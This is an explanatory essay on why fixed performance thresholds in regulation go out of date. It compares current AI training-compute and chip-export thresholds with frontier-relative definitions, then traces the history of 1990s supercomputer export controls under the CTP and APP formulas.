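# Why fixed performance thresholds for AI decay, and how frontier-relative definitions fare

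## What is a performance threshold for?

Governments often regulate computers, chips and AI models by setting a numerical threshold, such as a machine's speed or the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, and placing obligations or export restrictions on whatever exceeds it. Technology can advance past a threshold while the rule is still in force. Until January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a processor for AI work, to China with a presumption of denial. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the H200 was by then no longer at the cutting edge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, agreed to review such applications case by case.

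Governments used performance thresholds before today's AI industry existed. In the 1990s, US export rules classified computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), a measure of calculating speed. The United States has restricted AI chips in a similar way since October 2022, and lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, California and New York have since set thresholds for AI models themselves. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the growth in the computation used to train AI models at about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it grows tenfold in roughly twenty months, so any of these thresholds may soon cover many systems, even if it covered only a few when it became law.

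*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. The regulator compares a quantity of interest with a value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such rules are common; US law, for example, singles out banks with $250 billion or more in assets and limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. A threshold can fail because the value is in the wrong place, which the regulator can fix by raising or lowering it, or because the quantity no longer tracks what the regulator cares about, which a new value won't fix.

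### Totals and speeds

Two units recur in these laws and are easy to confuse. FLOP (floating-point operations) counts the total arithmetic operations performed, while FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs them. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for models, a developer would need about 53,000 such chips for a week, or about a thousand for a year. In practice it would need more, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

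A total suits models because it is the same whether a developer uses many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. This total, the model's training compute, correlates with the model's abilities. A chip has no such total when it leaves the factory. Its buyer may run it for a day or for five years, on weather forecasts or on language models, so an export official can judge it only by its speed. US chip rules express that speed as total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers.

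Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used both units. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and cloud providers to report computing clusters with fast networking that exceeded 10^20 operations per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two states have since written the same 10^26 threshold into law.

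### The numbers in December 2026

| Rule | Quantity | Limit | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute of a general-purpose model | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "high impact capabilities", which brings systemic-risk duties | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Training compute, including later fine-tuning | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; further duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
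| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | More than 10^26 operations | Close to California's, with faster incident reporting | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US chip rule of January 2026 | A chip's TPP and memory bandwidth | Less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case licence review for China and Macau, on conditions, instead of presumed denial | In force |
| US data-centre rule of November 2026 | Combined TPP provided to companies from China, Macau and other listed countries | More than 12,000,000 TPP | Licence requirement for the chips | In force since 19 November 2026 |

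Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high impact capabilities. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold this way, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

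California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as any foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers above a revenue limit count as large and have heavier duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue limits. Governor Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

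Both states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the rounds of training that follow the main run, towards the total. Heim and Koessler advised against this in 2024, when such rounds usually added about 1 per cent to the main run. Other companies also often fine-tune a model repeatedly after its release, so a regulator would have to keep measuring.

Officials' treatment of a licence application changes at 21,000 TPP per chip, but a company still needs a licence to ship an H200 to China. The November rule applies to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It requires a licence when a data centre, or a linked group of them, provides such customers with a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 570 chips at 21,000 TPP each would supply that much.

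### Why regulators measure a stand-in

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do and what people will do with it, and they would presumably regulate those things directly if they could see them in time. Bommasani and colleagues point out that different quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips. It can test the model's abilities only once the model exists, and it learns how many people rely on the model only after release. A rule about handling training data is of little use if a developer learns only after deployment that the rule applies to it.

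Heim and Koessler argue that compute also roughly tracks danger. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. More capable models tend to be riskier, because malicious users can do more with them and because ordinary users rely on them more, so their failures do more harm. Each step has exceptions, and the exceptions accumulate. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They defend it because the alternatives are harder to measure early, and because a compute limit applies mainly to companies that can afford to comply.

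Their claim that outsiders can verify compute deserves more caution. A cloud provider could in principle check a customer's figures against its own records of chip use. But Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up any independent technical means of checking such figures, and rely on what developers report. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier New York law on AI, warn that when companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, many may conclude that it does not.

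Despite these weaknesses, Heim and Koessler and the California group give much the same advice. A compute limit can serve as a cheap first filter that selects models for closer examination, but it should not by itself determine what a developer must do. Used this way, a limit that selects the wrong models does less harm, but the errors still matter. Over-inclusion, where the limit covers systems outside its purpose, uses the regulator's time and the developer's money on models of little interest. Under-inclusion, where it misses systems it was meant to cover, leaves those systems without closer examination. Regulators can't identify either error without knowing the limit's purpose, which the laws specify less clearly than the numerical threshold.

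### Leading systems and dangerous systems

A lawmaker may want a threshold to identify the leading systems, whose abilities nobody has yet had time to study and whose makers can usually afford the cost of reporting. Another aim is to identify every system capable of a given harm, such as helping an amateur produce a biological weapon, whoever built it and however many better systems exist. When a law passes, one number may serve both aims if only the most advanced models are close to being capable of the harm. The aims later require different numbers, as the leading systems improve and their earlier abilities become cheap to reproduce.

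In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature states a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" while sparing smaller companies behind it. A few lines later, it acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and leaves them to future legislation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't depend on how close a developer is to the frontier. The threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The statute therefore defines the harm in fixed terms but deliberately covers frontier developers first.

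The EU AI Act combines the aims more closely. Its definition of systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, refers to effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But Article 51 also directs the Commission to amend the limits when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art". A limit that rises with the state of the art will eventually stop covering models whose effects on public health have not changed.

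The H200 chip presents the same puzzle in hardware, since it is no slower now that newer chips exist. If the control was meant to keep Chinese developers a certain distance behind American ones, it made sense to consider relaxing it once the chip had fallen behind the leaders. The Bureau of Industry and Security did refer in January 2026 to maintaining US "technological superiority", and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, said that "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology" (statement reproduced in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). But if the control was meant to deny China enough computing power for some particular military use, better chips elsewhere were no reason to relax it. The bureau gave reasons of that kind for its data-centre rule ten months later, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced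 Semiconductors* (2026) described computing power sufficient to train models that could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage.

The purpose of a limit affects which way it should move. A limit for leading systems has to rise as the leaders' training runs grow. A limit for a level of danger may have to fall as algorithmic efficiency improves, because developers can then reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler list reasons to move a limit in either direction. As computing gets cheaper, more small developers cross a fixed limit, which is a reason to raise it, as is evidence that the models already covered are harmless. More numerous or more capable attackers would be a reason to lower it, while better defences in society could justify raising it again. So even a limit tied strictly to harm need not fall every year, although improving algorithmic efficiency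 is, on its own, a reason to lower it.

### Fixed and moving limits

Every limit in the table is an absolute threshold, a fixed number that changes only when someone amends it. A frontier-relative threshold is instead set at a distance from the leading system or systems, so it moves when they do. To measure that distance, the regulator needs a reference point, which can be a system, a group of systems or a statistic.

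Suppose a law sets an absolute threshold by covering every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. When the law passes, the largest model in the world has used 10^25 FLOP. A small company then trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which the law covers. Some years later, the largest model has used 10^27 FLOP. The small company's model now has one five-hundredth of the leader's compute, but the law still covers it and every newer model trained with that much compute.

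A frontier-relative law would instead cover any model with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest model. The limit would start at 10^24 FLOP, the same as before, and the small company's model would again be above it. When the largest model reached 10^27 FLOP, the limit would rise to 10^26 and the law would no longer cover the small company's model, even though the model could still do everything it could before.

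The moving limit works better for a regulator interested in the leaders, because the fixed one now covers too many models. But if the regulator is worried about a harm that the small company's model makes possible, the fixed limit is better, because it still covers that model and the moving one no longer does. If another developer used better methods to reach the same abilities with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, however, neither law would cover the new model, because its training compute would be below the fixed limit and far below the moving one.

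## How did ordinary computers overtake the export limits of the 1990s?

From 1991 to 2005, US officials tried to keep an absolute threshold for computers in step with the market. At first, they classed any machine rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more as a supercomputer. By 2002, ordinary computers had improved so much that officials saw little choice but to let buyers in China import machines with almost a thousand times that rating without a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the original supercomputer threshold.

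In 1984, the United States agreed with Japan, the other main manufacturer of supercomputers, to coordinate exports. For seven years, the two governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. They didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to think the decisions were arbitrary, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense departments. In 1991, the two governments replaced the list with a calculated performance threshold of 195 MTOPS.

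### How officials rated a computer

The MTOPS figure is a computer's composite theoretical performance (CTP). CoCom, the Western allies' export control committee, adopted the measure in 1990. The method for calculating it appears in *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department agency that later became the Bureau of Industry and Security.

An engineer starts with the processor's calculating rate, R. If an addition or a multiplication takes *t* microseconds, R is 1/*t* million operations per second, and the faster of the two operations counts. A processor that handles only whole numbers gets a third of the rate for its additions. The engineer then adjusts for word length, the number of bits in the numbers that the processor handles, by multiplying R by a factor L:

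L = 1/3 + (word length ÷ 96)

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, two-thirds for 32-bit numbers and a half for 16-bit numbers. R times L gives the theoretical performance (TP) of one processor.

A machine with several processors gets only partial credit for the extra ones, since processors that share a task lose time exchanging data. The engineer ranks them from fastest to slowest and adds them up:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

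When the processors have separate memories and communicate over data channels, the coefficient C is 0.75 for processors 2 to 32, 0.60 for 33 to 64, 0.45 for 65 to 256 and 0.30 for any beyond that. Slow channels can reduce it further.

A simplified machine of the mid-1990s might have eight processors that each run at 200 megahertz and complete one 64-bit operation per clock cycle. Each operation takes 0.005 microseconds, so R is 200. L is 1, so each processor has a TP of 200 MTOPS. The machine's CTP is 200 + (7 × 0.75 × 200), or 1,250 MTOPS. Any one of these processors would have counted as a supercomputer under the 1991 definition, but the definition that replaced it in February 1994 started at 1,500 MTOPS, which is more than all eight reach together. Two more processors would raise the machine's CTP to 1,550 MTOPS and make it a supercomputer under the new definition. Many real processors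 scored higher than these, because the rule counted a chip as two processors if it could add and multiply in the same cycle.

Gordon Bell, then chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, objected to the CTP formula in *If you like pointless exercises* (1991), while the government was still preparing to adopt it. He wrote that CTP "has no physical significance" because no machine could ever deliver the performance it implied. The older measure, processor data rate, was close to the speed that manufacturers advertised, and engineers could check it by experiment. CTP combined several kinds of operation with word length, data rates and what Bell called random constants. He argued that it would rate some machines too high and others too low compared with their performance on any real workload. A machine that performed quick logical operations on 16-bit data could score as well as one built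 for 64-bit scientific arithmetic.

Bell wanted officials to say what they were trying to prevent, such as weapons calculations or code-breaking, and then set limits using standard test programs suited to those tasks. He also suggested asking manufacturers to propose a measure that would change over time. The CTP formula did have advantages. Goodman and colleagues explain that its designers wanted something simple that would work for very different machines, whatever software they ran. A Commerce Department advisory committee considered one test program, Linpack, in 2000 and noted that a computer's score changes with its operating system, which the exporter may not know, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials could calculate CTP before a sale, but it was only a rough guide to what the buyer would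 be able to do.

### The limits and the machines

The Clinton administration proposed raising the supercomputer definition to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993. Japan would accept only 1,500, so the two governments settled on that. In January 1996, the United States began to apply different limits to four groups, or tiers, of countries:

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence.
- Tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
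- Tier 3 had fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, with separate limits for civilian and military buyers.
- Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing that counted as a high-performance computer.

The tier 3 limits caused most of the argument. The table compares them with the ratings of commercial machines. Its figures come from GAO, McLoughlin and Fergusson, Goodman and colleagues, and *Export Controls*, a GAO official's testimony to the Senate (Johnson, 2000).

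| Date | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Commercial machines of the time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4,000–5,000 for the strongest machines that Goodman and colleagues considered impossible to control in mid-1995 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Four- and eight-processor Pentium machines expected by July 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Processors of up to 3,500 already exportable to civilian buyers in China and Russia |
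| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 3,000–4,000 for the fastest mass-market processor; about 24,000 for a four-processor machine expected that autumn |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 6,500 for one Itanium processor; 190,000 for a server with 32 of them |

In December 2003, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced that the general control level, above which a computer counted as controlled at all, had also risen to 190,000 MTOPS, from 28,000. This level is separate from the tier 3 limits in the table, which are for a licence exception that let exporters ship controlled computers to tier 3 countries without applying for a licence.

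The civilian limit for tier 3 is the best one to follow, because it applied to the same kind of buyer in nearly the same countries throughout. It rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in just under six years, a factor of 27, so it doubled about every fifteen months. The limit for military buyers started at 2,000 MTOPS and doubled about every eleven months. The 1991 figure of 195 MTOPS is not directly comparable, because it defined a supercomputer for exports almost everywhere, while the later figures applied to particular countries. For comparison, Heim and Koessler report that the training compute of AI models grows fourfold each year, which means it doubles every six months.

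The civilian limit doubled every fifteen months on average, but the pace was very uneven. At the rate of the first three and a half years, it would have taken more than four years to double. From July 1999 to January 2002, it doubled about every seven and a half months.

Faster chips explain only part of that late surge. In August 2000, officials set the limit slightly above the 26,000 MTOPS of an eight-processor machine that they expected to be widely available early in 2001. The limit of January 2002 matched a 32-processor server. The individual chips had hardly changed, since GAO mentions a processor of 6,100 MTOPS due in autumn 2000 and the Itanium had 6,500. Most of the nearly sevenfold increase in the limit seems to have come from officials treating a much larger machine as ordinary.

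Desktop computers in these figures overtook older export limits, but none exceeded the civilian limit in force at the time. In 2000, the fastest mass-market processor had at least twice the rating that had defined a supercomputer in 1994. By 2004, some new desktops exceeded 7,000 MTOPS, the civilian limit set in January 1996. If officials had kept that limit, they would have been reviewing sales of office computers to China. Small servers and groups of linked computers were the machines that put pressure on each limit while it was in force.

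### Faster chips and expandable machines

Processor speeds rose quickly in the early 1990s. According to Goodman and colleagues, clock rates went from 40 megahertz to between 150 and 300 megahertz in a few years, and chips also began to carry out more than one instruction per cycle. By 1995, a workstation with one processor matched or exceeded a single-processor Cray Y-MP, a supercomputer of the late 1980s. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics early in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the supercomputer limit because the company's products now exceeded it.

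How companies sold these machines mattered as much as their speed. Makers of traditional supercomputers sold small numbers directly to customers and helped install and run the machines, so each one was fairly easy to track. Workstation makers sold through dealers and resellers, and typically replaced their high-end models every eighteen months to two years. An export official who wanted to keep a popular workstation out of a particular country had to monitor a whole distribution network.

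Buyers could also make a machine faster after it arrived. In the multiprocessor servers of the 1990s, several processors shared one memory and one operating system. Owners could upgrade most of these servers by switching them off, inserting more processor boards and restarting them. Cray's CS6400 could accept new processors while it was running. GAO gives the example of a computer with four processor slots, exported with only one processor installed. Officials rated it as a one-processor machine, but the customer could then buy three more uncontrolled processors to fill the empty slots.

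In 1999, a United States House select committee that had investigated technology transfers to China warned in *Changing High Performance Computer Technology Is Making Export Control More Difficult* that buyers could push a machine over the limit by adding processors. Another part of its report, *Concerns Over High Performance Computer Exporters' Ability to Review End-Users*, cited a Defense Department study of how this could work. A foreign buyer could declare the purchase of a system below 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors that were each below 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which exporters had to notify the government, without anyone having to report the additions.

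One remedy GAO listed was to rate a machine by the most processors it could hold. GAO also noted the objection that users could later install next-generation chips, which would make the maximum at the time of sale too low.

### Clusters

Clusters undermined the controls more than upgrades did. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers linked by a network and programmed to work together on one problem. Bell wrote in 1991 that it mattered less and less whether a customer bought one supercomputer or boxes of smaller parts that fell below the export limit.

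Under the formula in the government's 1994 rule, exporters did not add together the ratings of computers linked by a local area network. This made sense for offices, where a hundred networked desktops did not amount to a supercomputer. But it also allowed a buyer to build a powerful cluster from computers that each fell well below the limit.

In April 1998, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory built Avalon, a cluster of 70 commercially available processors, in four days for $150,000, using standard personal computer technology. The Select Committee gives its rating as 37,905 MTOPS, more than five times the tier 3 limit for civilian buyers at the time. Officials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the committee that networking added only about 10 per cent to the cost of the hardware in large systems. They also said that any country could have as much computing capability as it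 could afford, up to about 50,000 MTOPS. By 1999, a Commerce Department advisory committee knew of clusters with about 70,000 MTOPS.

These ratings overstate how much useful work clusters could do. A well-tuned program on a Cray could reach 80 to 90 per cent of its peak speed, while programs on parallel computers typically reached 10 to 20 per cent, because the processors were simpler and spent time waiting for data from one another. If those percentages applied to Avalon's rating, it would have done about as much useful work as a Cray-type machine of 4,000 to 9,500 MTOPS. This rough comparison puts Avalon around the 7,000 MTOPS limit instead of far above it.

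Experts from industry and government who met in October 1997 mostly doubted that clusters could replace supercomputers. They expected some problems to run easily on clusters, but others would need a major redesign of the software, and for many problems no redesign would make a cluster competitive. They thought that even if a hostile state collected enough processors, it would need several years to write the software, and by then the best computers would be about ten times faster.

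That last argument is reassuring only if the aim is to keep other countries behind the United States, not to stop them from running a particular calculation.

By 2000, there was more evidence against the controls. Livermore's analysts told GAO that the software for running a cluster was widely available and that programming one was no different from programming most other commercial parallel computers. Universities around the world were teaching the necessary methods. Clusters still performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. Los Alamos officials said a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because staff had to do by hand much of what a vendor's software would otherwise do. Livermore's analysts thought this would be less of a problem for China and India, where skilled labour was plentiful and cheap. GAO also found that an Indian computing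 centre was advertising its own cluster design. The centre was already on a US list of buyers that might divert technology to weapons programmes.

Controls on large individual machines therefore kept some value for work that a programmer could not divide among many processors, and for battlefield uses that needed very quick answers. The government had not established how much military work of that kind there was.

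### The delay that Congress added

Congress worried that fast computers were reaching weapons programmes, so it added its own requirements in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. Before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department. Commerce and other agencies, including the Defense, State and Energy departments, then had ten days to object. If any of them objected, the exporter needed a licence. Commerce also had to check on these computers after delivery.

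The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the availability of such computers from other countries, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security.

The figure of 2,000 MTOPS was out of date almost immediately. Goodman and colleagues predicted in 1995 that machines above that level would be widely available by 1997, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration later confirmed the prediction. The notification level nevertheless stayed at 2,000 until January 2000. If performance doubles every fifteen months, a six-month wait alone leaves a limit about a quarter below the trend. At the pace of 1999 to 2002, the same wait leaves it more than 40 per cent below.

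Licence limits for civilian buyers could rise at once, but notification levels took longer to change, so the two sometimes differed. On 30 August 2000, President Clinton announced that both would rise to 28,000 MTOPS for tier 3. The licence limit changed immediately, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. During those six months, a company could sell a four-processor machine of 24,000 MTOPS to a Chinese firm without a licence, but still had to give notice and wait ten days.

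The wait also led officials to rely on forecasts. They based the levels announced in July 1999 on computers they expected to reach the market a year later. This was a sensible response to the delay, but it made the limits depend on companies' predictions about their own products, and the companies had an interest in higher limits.

Inspectors also fell behind. Michael Garcia, the Commerce official in charge of enforcement, testified in January 2002 that about 700 inspections were outstanding. Some were for computers no longer advanced enough to control, the kind of waste that over-inclusion causes.

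Congress slowed increases in the export limits because it wanted to know what the country was giving up with each one. That could have justified the wait if the reports had answered the question, but GAO found that they didn't. Congress shortened the notice period to 60 days in October 2000, and the increase of January 2002 took effect about two months after its announcement. In May 2003, the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the requirements.

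### Could any limit be defended?

Goodman and colleagues gave the most systematic answer in 1995, arguing that controls make sense only if three premises hold: important military problems require fast computers, countries of concern have the expertise to work on those problems, and governments can keep those countries from getting the computers. If all three hold, officials can defend a limit set within a certain range.

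The lowest useful export limit is the rating of the most powerful computer that governments can't realistically control, or of the best one that the countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. A lower limit costs sellers money without keeping buyers from getting that much computing power. The highest useful limit is the rating needed for the least demanding military use above that level, because a higher limit would allow exports of computers capable of that use.

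The study put the bottom of the range at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It predicted that the bottom would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. One group of research and development uses required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, required at least about 10,000. The administration chose a civilian limit of 7,000 for January 1996, which was inside the range and at the level where the research uses began.

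The bottom of the range rises as commercial computers improve. Each military use also tends to need less computing over time, because programmers find better methods, so a design job that once required the world's fastest machine eventually runs on a workstation. A use drops out of the range when commercial machines can meet its requirements. Unless new, more demanding uses replace those that drop out, the range closes and no limit is defensible. Goodman and colleagues therefore wanted officials to recalculate the range at least once a year. They already suspected that most military uses were possible on computers whose export could not be controlled, or would be by 2000.

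Three years later, Goodman and Wolcott, now writing with Patrick Homer, concluded in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) that controls on hardware were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Fast computers had many military uses, but it was hard to find ones that were very important, that a country of concern would probably pursue effectively, and that an enforceable limit would seriously hold back.

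GAO criticised how the government applied this reasoning. Johnson testified in February 2000 that the administration justified higher limits by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", although no law or regulation defined either term. Officials said they relied on the definitions in the Stanford studies, which Johnson found too general to measure anything against. He also noted that most of the supply came from US companies, whose foreign subsidiaries had to obey US rules, and that the United States let companies export many of the necessary processors and components without a licence. Computers were therefore uncontrollable partly because the government had chosen not to control their parts. A stricter policy probably would not have lasted long, since companies were selling tens of thousands of these chips each month. But Johnson was right that officials had presented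 the bottom of the range as a fact about technology when it was a judgement about effort and cost.

GAO was harsher about the top of the range. The president's report of August 2000 discussed 22 military uses of computers. The 1998 Stanford study, which officials had used to prepare it, listed 172 that people had run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000. The president's report did not explain how any of them would affect national security if Russia or China could do the same. The count of 172 is based on the machines people used, which may have been more powerful than necessary. Still, the law required an assessment of all potential uses, and the Stanford study said it could not establish which countries could exploit which ones. It reported that the US national security community had answered few of its questions on the subject.

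GAO complained that the government had raised the limits without good reason, and also that the limits were ineffective because clusters could reach 70,000 MTOPS. These complaints are consistent if the controls had lost their purpose, even though the second sounds like a reason to raise the limits further. The limit allowed exports of computers powerful enough for many known military uses, yet it was below what buyers could already assemble. On the Stanford reasoning, this happens when the range closes. GAO asked for an expert panel to reconsider the whole system and for the Defense Department to work out what countermeasures the country needed. It didn't recommend a new limit. The Commerce and Defense departments accepted most of its findings about clusters and MTOPS but said they were already studying the matter. GAO asked for documents to show this and received none.

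Computer companies objected mainly to the measure. Representatives of three of them told GAO that MTOPS was archaic, and by 2000 government specialists agreed. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not reflect how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other parts of the machine. At a meeting in December 1997, experts had found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. An error of that size matters when a limit separates products with similar performance, but it is small compared with the 27-fold rise in the limit. Even with a perfect measure of individual machines, the limit would have needed raising almost as often, and it would still not have covered clusters.

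The companies also argued that the controls shifted sales to foreign competitors and so weakened the industry that US military strength depended on. McLoughlin and Fergusson cast some doubt on the scale of the problem. In 2004, computers and components sold to China were worth $780 million, about 3 per cent of US exports of such goods, and licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China came to about $35 million. But the limit had risen to 190,000 MTOPS by then, so these figures are weak evidence of what a limit of 7,000 would have cost.

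The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, concluded in 2001 that no measure of hardware would work and that the government should abandon the controls. President Clinton had said much the same in January of that year, but he kept the controls because the 1998 act required him to. Others preferred an imperfect measure that everyone understood to no measure at all. In 1991, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* had called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete and recommended levels that would track advances in computing. The government instead kept raising the threshold by hand until December 2005, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, the international body that succeeded CoCom, approved a new formula called adjusted peak performance.

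## Did the new formula of 2006 hold up better?

Adjusted peak performance (APP) was easier to calculate than CTP and a better guide to scientific computing power, but its limit went out of date in the same way. Between December 2005 and December 2021, the forty or so states in the Wassenaar Arrangement raised the limit from 0.75 to 70 weighted teraFLOPS (WT), about 93-fold. Raising the limit also cannot correct a fault in APP itself, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI developers mostly train models with shorter numbers, so a chip can become more useful for AI as its APP falls.

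### Why governments replaced CTP

In 2004, the US Defense and Energy departments assessed the government's computing needs and ran benchmark tests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), officials concluded that CTP did not adequately distinguish between computers built from cheap, widely sold processors and specially ordered machines such as vector supercomputers. A vector processor applies one instruction to a row of numbers at once, which suits some large scientific calculations. Officials considered vector machines much more important for national security.

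Much of the trouble came from multimedia instructions, which makers of ordinary processors had added to perform many quick operations on short numbers. Exporters had to count these operations in a computer's CTP, so the CTP could overstate the computer's scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

Since 1999, people had suggested alternatives ranging from counting processors to measuring how fast data moved between processors and memory. Officials found that these were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The United States and Japan jointly proposed APP instead, and the US adopted it in a rule that took effect on 24 April 2006. The rule kept CTP for some controls on microprocessors and the technology for making them, so for a time US exporters had to know both formulas.

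### How APP works

An engineer first works out each processor's rate, R, by multiplying the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications it can perform per cycle by its cycles per second. The engineer then multiplies each rate by a weight, W, and adds up the results:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The bureau described the 0.3 as a rough approximation of the two kinds of machine's past relative performance over a range of applications. One WT is a trillion weighted operations per second.

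Suppose a server has 64 ordinary processors, each of which runs at 3 gigahertz and completes four 64-bit operations per cycle. Each processor performs 12 billion operations per second, so the server performs 0.768 trillion. Multiplying by 0.3 gives an APP of 0.23 WT. If they were vector processors of the same speed, the APP would be 0.69 WT. Exceeding the 2006 limit of 0.75 WT would take 209 of the ordinary processors or 70 of the vector ones.

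APP is simpler than CTP because it counts every extra processor in full and ignores operations on short numbers. It is still a theoretical peak, since the engineer has to count all the operations that the manufacturer's brochure claims the computer can perform simultaneously. Gordon Bell's objection to CTP, that no machine could deliver the performance it implied, therefore applies to APP too, although APP's weights correct for some of the gap between theoretical and actual performance.

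### An increase inside the change of units

The new limit was also much higher than the old one, though the change of units makes this hard to see. CTP gave full credit to the first processor and 75 per cent to each of the others. For a large computer with ordinary processors that share memory, and a CTP that comes entirely from 64-bit arithmetic, the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS therefore corresponds to about 0.25 trillion operations per second. With a weight of 0.3, that is an APP of 0.076 WT, about a tenth of the new limit.

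For a vector machine, the same calculation gives 0.23 WT, so the limit rose only about threefold. Officials intended this difference, because they wanted to release ordinary machines and keep control of the special ones. The limit for ordinary machines rose tenfold between January 2002 and April 2006, doubling about every fifteen months, the same pace as the civilian limit for tier 3 countries between 1996 and 2002. If short-number operations had inflated a machine's CTP, the real increase was larger.

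Officials based the 0.75 WT level on the Defense and Energy departments' own computers and benchmarks, the government's ability to control the best technology, what tier 3 countries could achieve, and fair treatment of competing products. They also considered Chinese clusters, built from ordinary parts, that were already on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers. The level therefore depended partly on military use and partly on what buyers could already get without a licence.

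### The limit since 2006

The table shows some of the later increases. Its figures come mainly from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) and WorldECR (2017), a trade journal on export controls.

| Wassenaar agreement | US rule | Limit (WT) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | April 2006 | 0.75 |
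| December 2011 | July 2012 | 3.0 |
| December 2015 | September 2016 | 12.5 |
| December 2016 | August 2017 | 16 |
| December 2017 | October 2018 | 29 |
| December 2021 | February 2023 | 70 |

From the first agreement to the last, the limit doubled about every 29 months, roughly half the pace of the 1996–2002 increases. As before, the pace was uneven. The limit doubled about every 20 months between December 2015 and December 2017, but only every 38 months over the next four years.

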